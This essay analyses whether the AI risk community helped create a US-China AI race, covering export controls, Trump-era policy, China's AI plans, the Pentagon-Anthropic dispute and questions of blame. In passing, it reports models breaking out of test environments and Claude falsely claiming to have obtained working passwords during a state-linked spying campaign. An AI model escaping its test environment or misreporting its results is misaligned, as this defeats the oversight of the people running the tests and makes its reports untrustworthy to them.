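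By then there were few legal sales left to restrict. The H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, but Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for it, according to AsiaOne. Two days after the new rules, Bloomberg published *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia had persuaded Washington to allow the sales, but Beijing had restricted imports of the chips.

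Trump's position on selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips has been unclear. In Shenzhen that week he said he would approve their sale in two or three years, because Nvidia would have something better by then, according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). On 29 November reporters asked him whether China should have access to the chips, and he said no, according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026). The two answers are consistent if by "no" he meant "not yet". In that case his position was close to the policy of keeping China a generation or two behind, which Jake Sullivan had abandoned in 2022.

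Many members of Congress wanted something stricter. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China in Two* (2026) reported that a chip export bill, the AI Overwatch Act, had reached the negotiations over the annual defence bill. At the end of November, lawmakers were also trying to rush through a bill that would ban all sales of Nvidia chips to China for 18 months, according to Kommersant. In early December they were still weighing stricter controls, and a Washington Sun report was headlined *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval* (2026).

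### Speeding up at home

The push to speed up AI development at home grew stronger. Trump had already revoked Biden's order on safe AI, and his officials promised in the Action Plan to remove regulatory barriers and build infrastructure faster. The effort extended to raw materials. According to Phenomenal World, the Interior Department removed protections from public lands to speed up mining, and the Pentagon took an ownership stake in a rare earth mine in California.

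Trump stuck to this policy when it became unpopular. By the summer of 2026, as Superville and Tang reported, politicians in both parties were distancing themselves from data centres because voters worried about farmland, water and electricity bills, but Trump continued to support the centres.

In one partial exception, worry about China delayed a mild safety measure but did not prevent it. In 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on AI because, he said, it could hinder America's competition with China. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order, which asked companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release, according to a June article from the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

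The test gives a clear result on acceleration, since the government sped up after the AI risk community lost its place in the executive branch. If anything, the community had been slowing things down, because its ideas had influenced the safety rules that Trump revoked.

### The talks with China

The Trump administration also became more willing to talk to China about AI, although not to accept limits. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The former officials in the article supported the talks partly because they expected them to show Washington how far China had got and where it was vulnerable, so their support did not necessarily mean they wanted the race to end.

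China's Commerce Ministry said the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations (quoted in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two sides scheduled another round for November. Besides the channel for AI incidents, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

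Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the new dialogue would let the two countries share methods of testing AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government had yet announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

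In Shenzhen, besides their agreement on military AI, Trump and Xi promised to establish what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails". These were commitments in principle, and Trump still opposed global rules. The two leaders planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they would also discuss the future of their tariff truce.

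The talks more likely came about because of trade than because a community that encouraged rivalry had left the government. Trump wanted a deal with China in 2026, and it was easy to add AI to meetings that were already taking place. The community's departure is a weaker explanation because many of its members had wanted such talks all along, and Sullivan had urged Trump to seek a global framework for AI with Xi.

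### Could the hawks keep the controls strict by themselves?

The test gives its clearest results for rhetoric and acceleration. Both continued or grew under officials who were not beholden to the AI risk community, so the community was not a necessary cause of either in 2025 and 2026. The export controls, the part of the US posture most closely tied to the community, became negotiable once its allies had left government.

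A former Commerce official told The Wire China that people had broadly expected the Trump administration to be stricter than Biden's on export controls, especially towards China. One would predict the same if China hawks had been the main force behind the policy. Instead, the administration approved H20 sales over the hawks' objections. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick that the decision was "a strategic misstep", but the administration did not reverse it.

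This is some evidence that the hawks alone could not have kept the controls strict against Nvidia and a president who wanted a trade deal. It also supports the view that Nvidia could have blocked the first ban if it had not been proposed until 2025, which would mean that Biden's White House group had a lasting effect.

But many of the hawks' own experts had also gone. In April 2025, after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer, Trump fired David Feith, whom he had appointed months earlier to run technology policy on the National Security Council. The administration later closed Feith's directorate. The State Department closed its office for emerging technology in July. The Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences.

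The government lost most of the people who understood chips, whether or not they had ties to the AI risk community. One former official compared the result to trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons "with no physicists". The policy might have held up better if Feith's directorate had stayed after the Biden team left, so this test cannot show how much of the loosening was due to the community's absence.

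### Reasons the test may mislead

The test can show only whether the community was sustaining the posture in 2025, not whether it had helped start it, because a posture can outlast the people who started it. Trump's officials inherited export rules that covered all of China and a public that had heard about the AI race for years. When Bessent defended the H200 as the best chip China could buy, he was using a kind of limit that the Biden team had created. The continued rhetoric is therefore weak evidence about who popularised it.

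Members of the community lost their government posts, but they and their allies kept lobbying from outside. Amodei argued for chip controls in early 2025, and analysts at RAND continued to publish on them. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), by then at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that Chinese laboratories were copying American models to make up for a shortage of compute. He also described a competition over whose AI the rest of the world would adopt, which suggests that Sacks's view of the race had spread to its critics. The strictest proposals of 2026 also came from Congress. Some of the pressure for new controls may therefore have come from this community, even though the test depends on its absence.

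The rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek also makes it harder to tell what effect the change of officials had. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration. The model was roughly as good as some of OpenAI's and far more efficient, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value after the release. A strong Chinese model gave Americans a new reason to talk about a race and made some of them doubt that the chip controls worked. DeepSeek could therefore have led to louder rhetoric and weaker controls, just as the community's departure could have.

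Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's success counted against the controls because the company had either done without American chips, which meant China did not need them, or smuggled them in, as a House committee concluded, which meant the ban did not work. But a Chinese company could have trained its models on chips it had bought legally, since Nvidia sold China slightly weakened versions of its best chips until Washington banned those too in October 2023. Controls can also slow a rival down without stopping it.

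The dates suggest that DeepSeek was not the main reason for the loosening. In April 2025, three months after R1 appeared, the administration tightened the rules by banning the H20. It reversed that decision in July. In between, Huang lobbied the president and Washington bargained with Beijing over rare earths, and both are better explanations for the reversal than R1.

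## Whether American policy set China racing

A race requires at least two countries trying to win. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who want America to race commonly claim China would race whatever America did. The opposite view is that China was mostly doing something else, and that American measures pushed it towards the race Washington feared.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

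Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the University of Cambridge, doubts that China was racing at all. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), he writes that the story of a US–China race for global dominance through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reprints the passage from an earlier version of his paper.

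His claim is narrower than his title. He accepts that China and America compete in AI, but denies that both are racing to superintelligence in the belief that the winner will dominate the world. He finds that story almost only in the West. He argues that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had earlier taken China's ambitions seriously. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote that race rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", such as China's goal of global leadership. The two positions are compatible if a country can want to lead the world in AI without expecting superintelligence.

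He also does not dismiss the possibility of a permanent lead. He worries that some officials will act on this idea while others consider it a fantasy, and he asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if governments had disagreed wildly about how destructive the bomb was. Like Aschenbrenner's critics, he fears that the story could become self-fulfilling.

### China's plans and spending

Published Chinese policy mostly supports him. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as China's most comprehensive plan for AI, is about spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That phrase may sound grander in English than in Chinese,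 because the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

Transformer also found no concerted effort by the Chinese government to centralise compute, which a state project to build AGI by the American method would need. Spending was much lower than in the United States too. Zhipu, a Chinese company that wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, including money from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent.

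The spending figures are weaker evidence than the plans. By then Washington had cut China off from the best chips, so low spending on compute may reflect the controls rather than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make no sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. Her point doesn't settle what they would do with more of both. One start-up's fundraising is also a poor measure of a country's effort. Amadori and colleagues cite a Chinese announcement of one trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, for AI and robotics.

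On the other side, China announced its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, five years before the October 2022 export controls, though the plan is also consistent with ordinary industrial ambition. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to pursue AGI, so their companies may be racing even if their government is not.

CSET challenges Ó hÉigeartaigh more directly. Its researchers argue that China is ahead of America in spreading AI through society but "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They describe several lines of research, including large language models, AI that imitates the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think the embodied approach is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI. If they are right, putting AI into factories and robots could be a step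 towards AGI as well as an economic policy, so the AI+ Initiative would be weaker evidence that China has little interest in AGI. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that Western developers may struggle to switch approaches if language models don't lead to general intelligence.

CSET had often played down Chinese strength, so its researchers are not habitual alarmists. But a government can fund several kinds of AGI research without expecting results soon or believing that the first country to succeed will win for good. CSET's evidence indicates that the research exists, but is little evidence of that belief. The public record is consistent with China wanting to lead in AI and exploring AGI without having started a crash programme, though a secret programme might leave no trace in published plans.

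### Making chips at home

The October 2022 controls most likely strengthened China's effort to make its own chips, but that effort was already well under way. China's main state chip fund, often called the Big Fund, began in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. A second round in 2019 raised about 204 billion, and a third in 2024 raised 344 billion. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third, which came after the controls, was 69% larger than the second, but three figures are not enough to establish why growth was faster.

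The controls may have had more influence on Chinese companies than on the state. Companies that could buy Nvidia's best chips had little reason to use Huawei's worse ones. Once the controls blocked those purchases, Chinese chipmakers had the captive market that Carrick Flynn had warned about in 2020. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, describes Huawei's attempt to rebuild China's whole AI chip supply chain. He adds that even Eric Schmidt, whose commission had recommended tighter controls, now more or less admits that the controls sped China up.

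Trump's first-term measures, however, had already forced Huawei to look for Chinese suppliers, so its recovery is at least as much a response to them as to Biden's controls. That fits Tarun Chhabra's view that China had already decided to stop relying on America, though he has an interest in that view because it puts less of the blame on his own policy.

The effect of American policy on China may be hard to undo. Chinese leaders restricted imports of Nvidia's chips after Washington allowed sales of the H200, so they did not simply want the best available hardware.

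Sun (2026) suggests another way that controls could backfire in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*. When resources are scarce, Chinese companies depend more on the government and so have more reason to follow its priorities. These incentives need not lead to a race to AGI. If Beijing's priority is to spread AI through industry, as its published plans suggest, closer ties to the state might draw companies away from AGI.

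There is good evidence that China wants to be self-sufficient in chips, and it is reasonable to think that the controls made it want this more. But this does not show that the controls made China race to AGI, since any country that lost access to an important foreign technology might try to make its own.

Triolo's greatest fear is that Beijing might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if it believed that American companies were close to reaching AGI with Taiwanese chips. This forecast depends on Chinese leaders accepting the American idea that AGI brings decisive power. Triolo thinks that officials in Beijing know of the idea but have probably not thought through what it implies.

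### Limits on minerals and AI models

China's clearest retaliation came on 3 December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States one day after Washington widened its chip export controls. Manufacturers use these minerals in electronics and weapons.

China's limits on rare earths have more than one cause. In 2025, Triolo classed them as retaliation for American controls. He expected them to stop production at some electric car makers and eventually force Western countries to build new supply chains. But Beijing introduced the limits that April, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the trade war is the more immediate cause. Export controls seem to have mattered more in the next round. According to Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan linked Beijing's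 escalation in autumn 2025 to Washington's decision on 29 September to expand its controls. Many people in Washington thought the response was disproportionate.

Long before the chip rules, China had found that its rare earths gave it leverage. In 2010, shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan stopped during a dispute over islands. American policy gave Beijing new reasons to use that leverage, but retaliating in a trade dispute is different from racing to build AGI.

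China's possible limits on exports of AI models are more relevant to the question of a race. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) relays a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss licences or restrictions for their most advanced models. The officials were also considering whether to make theft or leaks of the technology an offence under the national security law. Less than four weeks earlier, the US Commerce Department had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5.

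The timing suggests imitation or retaliation, but Chinese officials also had their own reason. The Chinese company Z.ai had a model almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding weaknesses in software, and any government might hesitate to let such a model spread. China had also restricted exports of AI technology before, adding recommendation algorithms to its export control list in August 2020, weeks after Trump moved against TikTok.

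The talks are still a warning sign. Rendall and colleagues doubted that a race was under way partly because they did not see in AI the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. If China and America both treat their best models as state secrets, that argument will be much weaker.

### Researchers and safety proposals

China and America had unusually close ties in AI research before the controls. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites a count of 64,325 AI publications with Chinese and American co-authors between 2010 and 2021. That was nearly three times the number for Britain and America, the next most productive pair.

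By 2025 Chinese authorities were telling leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report that Amadori and colleagues cite. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might have to reveal confidential information, or that America might detain them as leverage in negotiations. Both fears could have arisen without the chip controls, since Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief in 2018 at America's request, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 had given China more secrets to protect. The warnings show that China had come to see its AI experts as a national asset, but the controls are only one possible reason for that change.

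Chinese distrust of American safety proposals is easier to find than to explain. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Dario Amodei and other American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had spent years asking Washington to keep chips from China, so Chinese officials had reason to suspect his motives. But a country that is behind has reason to oppose a slowdown whoever proposes it, and Trump also opposed this one, even though the United States was ahead.

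Some engineers are also distrustful. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a popular blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. But he described pressure from other companies, whose models would make his skills obsolete even if he slowed down, and did not present his work as an effort to beat America.

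According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), many people in China find warnings of an AI apocalypse remote and Western, and rely on a strong government to shut down a dangerous system. These reasons for scepticism have little to do with trade or chips.

Many others in China take the warnings seriously. Carnegie Endowment (2024) researchers found that prominent Chinese scientists and policy advisers began publicly discussing the safety of advanced AI around 2020. One of them, Wen Gao, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI and how to control them. These concerns therefore began before the chip controls and continued after them. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), an influential Chinese technology outlet faithfully summarized an essay by Amodei on AI risk that year and called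 him "gentle and elegant". His support for the controls had evidently not turned every Chinese reader against him.

American policy has done more visible damage to official cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List and that Western governments left Chinese bodies out of their network of AI safety institutes. Race rhetoric also did harm. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That is one person's testimony, but it describes how American rhetoric could directly weaken Chinese opponents of a race.

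Triolo went further and argued that American policy would continue to prevent an international safety regime. The US–China talks of 2026 are evidence against such a strong claim, although they produced no binding limits.

### Should anyone call export controls "AI safety"?

Zilan Qian, whom *Bridge or Border* identifies as a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks that American researchers create some of this distrust. In a post titled "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", she described Americans who told Chinese people about their work on export controls and expected them to approve. She argued that treating the controls as safety work makes it harder to promote real safety work in China. She used the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that where people sit affects what they think.

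In *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a critic who works on export controls agreed that the Americans had been foolish, but thought they had misunderstood the policy rather than mislabelled it. According to the critic, the Americans reasoned that everyone wants to avoid extinction and that fewer powerful AI systems mean less danger, so everyone should support export controls. They forgot to ask who would keep the chips. The critic argued that a policy can reduce the danger to everyone and still create winners and losers, and that nobody should expect the losers to welcome it.

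The two also disagree about whether a government can restrict China and cooperate with it on safety. Qian argues, in the critic's summary, that China will not take safety advice from a country that is trying to hold it back. The critic replies that different organisations can handle restriction and cooperation, and that Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. The Chinese safety research that began around 2020 supports this reply. But Qian's objection is stronger for treaties than for domestic safety rules, because an agreement to slow down together requires some trust, while a country can protect itself from its own AI systems without trusting anyone.

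The critic compared export controls to limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, which have not stopped countries from cooperating on the safety of nuclear power. The comparison makes the controls look better than they are, because China never agreed to go without advanced chips. Most countries without nuclear weapons agreed by treaty not to acquire them, and China joined the same treaty as a recognised nuclear power.

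The critic conceded that trying to stop China from developing frontier models harmed cooperation unnecessarily, because the models of the time did not seem dangerous enough to justify it. One compromise would be to ban chip sales but let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, while the providers watched for dangerous uses. In November 2026 the US government restricted the rentals as well.

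## How much blame the AI risk community has earned

Causing a harm is different from being to blame for it. Most people would blame a drunk driver who gets home without hurting anyone, but not a careful driver who hits a child running into the road. So even a complete account of what caused the race posture would not settle how much blame the AI risk community deserves.

People usually judge blame by how much someone contributed to the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, whether they intended it, and whether they could reasonably have taken a better alternative. The answers may differ between members of the community and between parts of the race posture.

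Blame also requires a harm. Someone who thinks the October 2022 export controls made the world safer will credit the people behind them. The critics mostly assume that the race is dangerous, and many of the people they accuse believe this too.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Jacobin, and Triolo in The Cairo Review, focused on the chip controls when considering how the AI risk community contributed to the race. In March 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic prompted Gary Marcus and Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, to argue that the community's warnings themselves had contributed.

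In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract to supply its Claude models to the Pentagon, according to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*. The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later demanded the freedom to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The talks collapsed over a clause that stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to analyse bulk commercial data, according to *The future we feared is already here*, a column in the Oman Observer. The government can buy such data legally and learn a great deal about Americans from it.

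In late February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline. Dario Amodei refused to give way, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries, such as Huawei. OpenAI took the work that night. Sam Altman said his company would keep the same two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but he let the Pentagon decide what counted as either.

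The courts have since disagreed about the label. In August a California judge called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different rule. The Pentagon could therefore go on removing Claude from its systems (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

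Mock argued that effective altruists and their allies had spent most of a decade calling AI the most consequential technology in history, and that once policymakers and journalists accepted this, nobody could argue for governing AI like a normal technology. In Mock's account, the campaigners had worried about machines that disobey their makers, but had not considered what impulsive officials might do with a technology they had heard described as "the hinge of history". Mock compared Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched McDonald's advertisements all day and is then driven past a McDonald's. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes Mock at length.

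Marcus agreed and added that the warnings gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He wrote only that hype was "perhaps" part of the reason for Hegseth's aggression.

Neither critic offers evidence of what Hegseth had read or heard, and there are simpler explanations. Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic was the only leading AI company whose models the Pentagon could use on classified networks. American forces had reportedly used Claude in January, when they captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Hegseth could have wanted a useful tool without the supplier's restrictions even if he did not believe in AGI. jasmi.news suggests that he wanted to frighten other companies by making an example of one that had defied the administration.

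Some of Trump's officials had also rejected the message that supposedly made them covet AI. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". These officials may have absorbed the vaguer idea that AI was vital to national power, but they could have got that from companies and generals. Platformer reports that a new frontier model made officials reconsider AI safety about a year after Vance's speech, so they seem to have responded more to what AI could do than to predictions about it.

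Marcus also goes too far when he writes that governments have taken the technology "by force". The Pentagon threatened and punished Anthropic, but it then gave up Claude and bought from a competitor. The charge is a possible but unproven explanation of this dispute, and a weaker one of the whole race posture, because Washington was already talking about a race in 2017.

### Were the warnings hype?

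Marcus and Mock combine their causal claim with the premise that the warnings were hype. Either could be true without the other, since an accurate warning might make an official want AI just as an exaggerated one might. But the premise matters for blame, because people who exaggerate can stop exaggerating, whereas people who tell the truth can avoid the same result only by keeping quiet or by choosing their words and audience differently.

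Mock thought the community's predictions had been wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus quoted a draft from summer 2025 in which he argued that forecasts of AGI within two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test". He said language models invented facts, reasoned badly and failed at simple instructions. He could hardly find a domain where they worked without human help, and he saw no evidence that they could outdo scientists and technologists except in menial work, such as autocompleting code.

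Most of that list is now out of date. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. That November Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign, with people making only a few of the decisions. By September 2026 sceptics who had once insisted that AI would never reason or discover anything new were saying only that it would never overturn a scientific paradigm, as the podcast host Nathan Labenz observed in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*. He also mentioned models that had broken out of their test environments. The campaigners had described this kind of unintended behaviour as one of the dangers of AI.

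Marcus has a stronger case on reliability and dates. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes claimed during the spying campaign to have obtained passwords that did not work, which should worry anyone who wants to use such systems in war. Marcus also doubted that AGI would arrive within two to three years. That period has not yet passed, so forecasts of AGI by 2027 or 2028 could still prove wrong.

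But Marcus and Mock were mistaken on the point that matters most for blame. The campaigners told officials that AI would soon be extremely powerful and hard to control, and by late 2026 that described AI much better than "hype" did. Individuals who gave confident dates may still have exaggerated. The remaining charge against the rest is that they told the truth without thinking enough about who was listening.

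### Self-criticism after the Manhattan Project proposal

Some members of the community had already blamed themselves. When a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, one person wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had cried all day. "And we contributed to this," the commenter added, calling the community "totally careless and self aggrandizing". They also doubted that Leopold Aschenbrenner would have written *Situational Awareness* without the community's ideas and the mentors he found in it.

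Another participant was equally unhappy about the proposal but did not feel responsible. Aschenbrenner had drawn his own conclusions about China, and his mentors had presumably not hoped for an arms race. This participant compared the community to the physicists of the 1930s. Nuclear weapons would not have existed without them, but that does not mean all of them were to blame for the bomb, and it is unclear whether better ethical norms among physicists would have prevented it.

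The comparison with nuclear physicists works well for people who only developed the ideas. A philosopher who asked in 2014 what superhuman AI might do is in roughly the same position as a physicist who studied the atomic nucleus. The comparison works less well for people who urged a government to act. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists, feared a German bomb and in 1939 helped persuade Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about it. Szilard had good reasons, but he carries more responsibility for the Manhattan Project than a colleague who only did research.

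Later evidence can also change the judgement. In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, Gwern Branwen argued that the Manhattan Project's leaders should have asked what they were racing for once it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. By the same reasoning, someone who called for a race to AGI in 2024 is more to blame if they kept calling for it after looking for a Chinese crash programme and finding none.

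A third, harsher commenter on the forum argued that the AI safety movement had always tried to convince people that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, so it had no right to be shocked when some of them ignored the danger and decided to build it first. Somebody replied by asking whether advocates should have lied, and pointed out that a substantial part of the movement had kept quiet about AI's potential, and had urged others to do so, for fear of exactly this result. Any blame the movement deserves therefore should not fall equally on all its members.

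That seems right, and it applies well beyond the forum. Researchers who spent their careers testing models for dangerous abilities and never advised anyone on China are not responsible for the chip controls just because the same foundation paid their salaries.

### What they could have foreseen

In 2017 Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned that a race between America and China could create a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes. He also had access to policymakers. That November, according to the programme, he spoke on AI safety at CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* in Washington, where Eric Schmidt gave a keynote address.

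Others in the community held similar views. In a talk to effective altruists in Boston that year, Allan Dafoe warned that advanced AI could be "profoundly destabilizing" for international politics. A month after the October 2022 controls, a draft titled *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cited a long-standing literature in which competition leads to greater risk-taking. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) listed an AI race as one of four main sources of catastrophe. The community understood the danger of racing better than almost anyone in Washington, so it cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

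People may know that a race is dangerous without knowing that their own work will contribute to it. Many supporters of export controls believed that a large American lead would make the race less dangerous. When ChinaTalk asked Amodei in February 2025 how he reconciled his earlier warnings with his support for the controls, he said that the two "aren't really opposed" and that he worried about America and China being equally matched.

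That position is coherent, but it was a gamble that could succeed only if the controls preserved a real lead, America used some of that lead to be careful, and China's reaction did not cancel the benefit. Supporters of the controls could have heard from people like Habryka, who shared their fears about AI, that the controls might make a race worse. They were careless if they never considered this warning, but if they weighed it and reasonably rejected it, they made a judgement that others dispute.

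Labenz believes Amodei judged wrongly. In the same Cognitive Revolution episode, he sides with "Dario of 2017" and argues that antagonising China makes slowing down much harder. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, which gave Labenz a reason to be gentler. The Current Affairs essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* was harsher. It called Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies "childlike", and argued that great-power rivalry is suicidally reckless if AI is as dangerous as its makers say.

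That last argument is a fair test of consistency, and it makes Amodei's position harder to defend than an ordinary hawk's. Unlike someone who thinks AI is merely useful, Amodei has to show that a Chinese lead would be bad enough to justify adding to a danger he describes as extreme.

### What they wanted

Members of the community differ most in their intentions. Aschenbrenner wanted America to mobilise and beat China, and according to Transformer he now runs a hedge fund of more than $1.5 billion that invests based on his forecasts. Katja Grace and Max Tegmark argued against racing. Open Philanthropy said it founded CSET partly because it worried about the pursuit of technological superiority. If CSET helped bring about such a pursuit, Open Philanthropy may have been negligent, but it did not want that outcome.

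Amodei falls between Aschenbrenner and Grace. In a January 2026 essay that Semafor summarised in *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* contrasts him and Sam Altman with companies that profit directly from the threat of conflict. It finds that their early writings show a deep conviction that AI is winner-take-all and that an adversary must not get there first.

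Sincerity is a good answer to the charge of cynicism, but it doesn't make the result an accident. Amodei meant to deny China chips and keep democracies ahead, even if he did not want the catastrophe a race might bring. If an arsonist burns down a warehouse for the insurance money and kills a watchman he didn't know was there, people blame him for the death as well as the fire, though he intended only the fire. Amodei's aims were far better than an arsonist's, but he too is responsible for the foreseeable effects of what he chose to do.

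### The charge that safety helps China

Critics on the political right accuse the community of the opposite fault. Erwin, who works for the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, compares effective altruists to hippies who thought America could get along with the Soviets by destroying its own nuclear weapons. He argues that licensing and oversight would hold back American companies while China pulled ahead. The headline of his article says effective altruists want China to win, but the article supports at most the claim that they don't care whether they slow America down.

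Much of Erwin's evidence is the same as Jacobin's: rich donors paid for think tanks and for people close to government. He does not mention export controls, which many of the same people supported.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, answers this sort of charge by estimating how much safety laws would cost. The leading safety bills, such as California's SB 53, would make the biggest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. Alexander estimated the direct cost of testing at $25 million for a model that cost at least $25 billion to train, or 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity might raise the total to 1%, and he added another 1% for the next round of laws. If America has ten times as much computing power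 as China, a 2% rise in costs would reduce its effective lead to about 9.8 times.

Chip sales would matter far more. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to 10 times, and large legal sales of advanced chips would cut it to about twice as much. Yet David Sacks and others who attacked safety rules for helping China had supported selling chips to China.

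Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of these points but not the estimate of 1 to 2%. About 2.5% of Facebook's staff work in its legal department, and the blog argues that the department slows the company by much more than 2.5%. Rules can also accumulate. And if Chinese leaders came to believe in superintelligence, they could redirect money to it quickly, so a small delay might matter more than Alexander assumes.

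Alexander's figures also apply only to modest laws. When Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow down while safety measures caught up, he was asking them to give up much more. The charge is therefore weak against the safety laws that legislators have seriously considered. It is stronger against a pause by America alone, which would lose the country some of its lead, but Alexander points out that most people who want a pause want it to bind China too.

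Critics accuse the AI risk community both of starting the race and of losing it. These accusations do not cancel each other out, because they concern different actions. Jacobin objects to restrictions on China, and Erwin objects to rules for American companies. Both criticisms could be right, or both wrong, so the community cannot answer either by pointing to the other. The two critics also have different ideas of harm, since Jacobin fears a new cold war and Erwin is worried about losing one.

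A good answer to one charge may even support the other. To reassure people who think like Erwin, Alexander wrote that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China". He also cited a report that effective altruists in Washington were behind some of the strongest bills for preserving American supremacy in AI. Jacobin would take that as an admission that its own charge is right.

### Better alternatives

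Some critics write as if the community's alternative was to stay silent. Silence would have done serious harm, because officials would have heard about powerful AI only from the companies selling it, and the public would have had less warning of the danger. Many in the community did stay silent for years, and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

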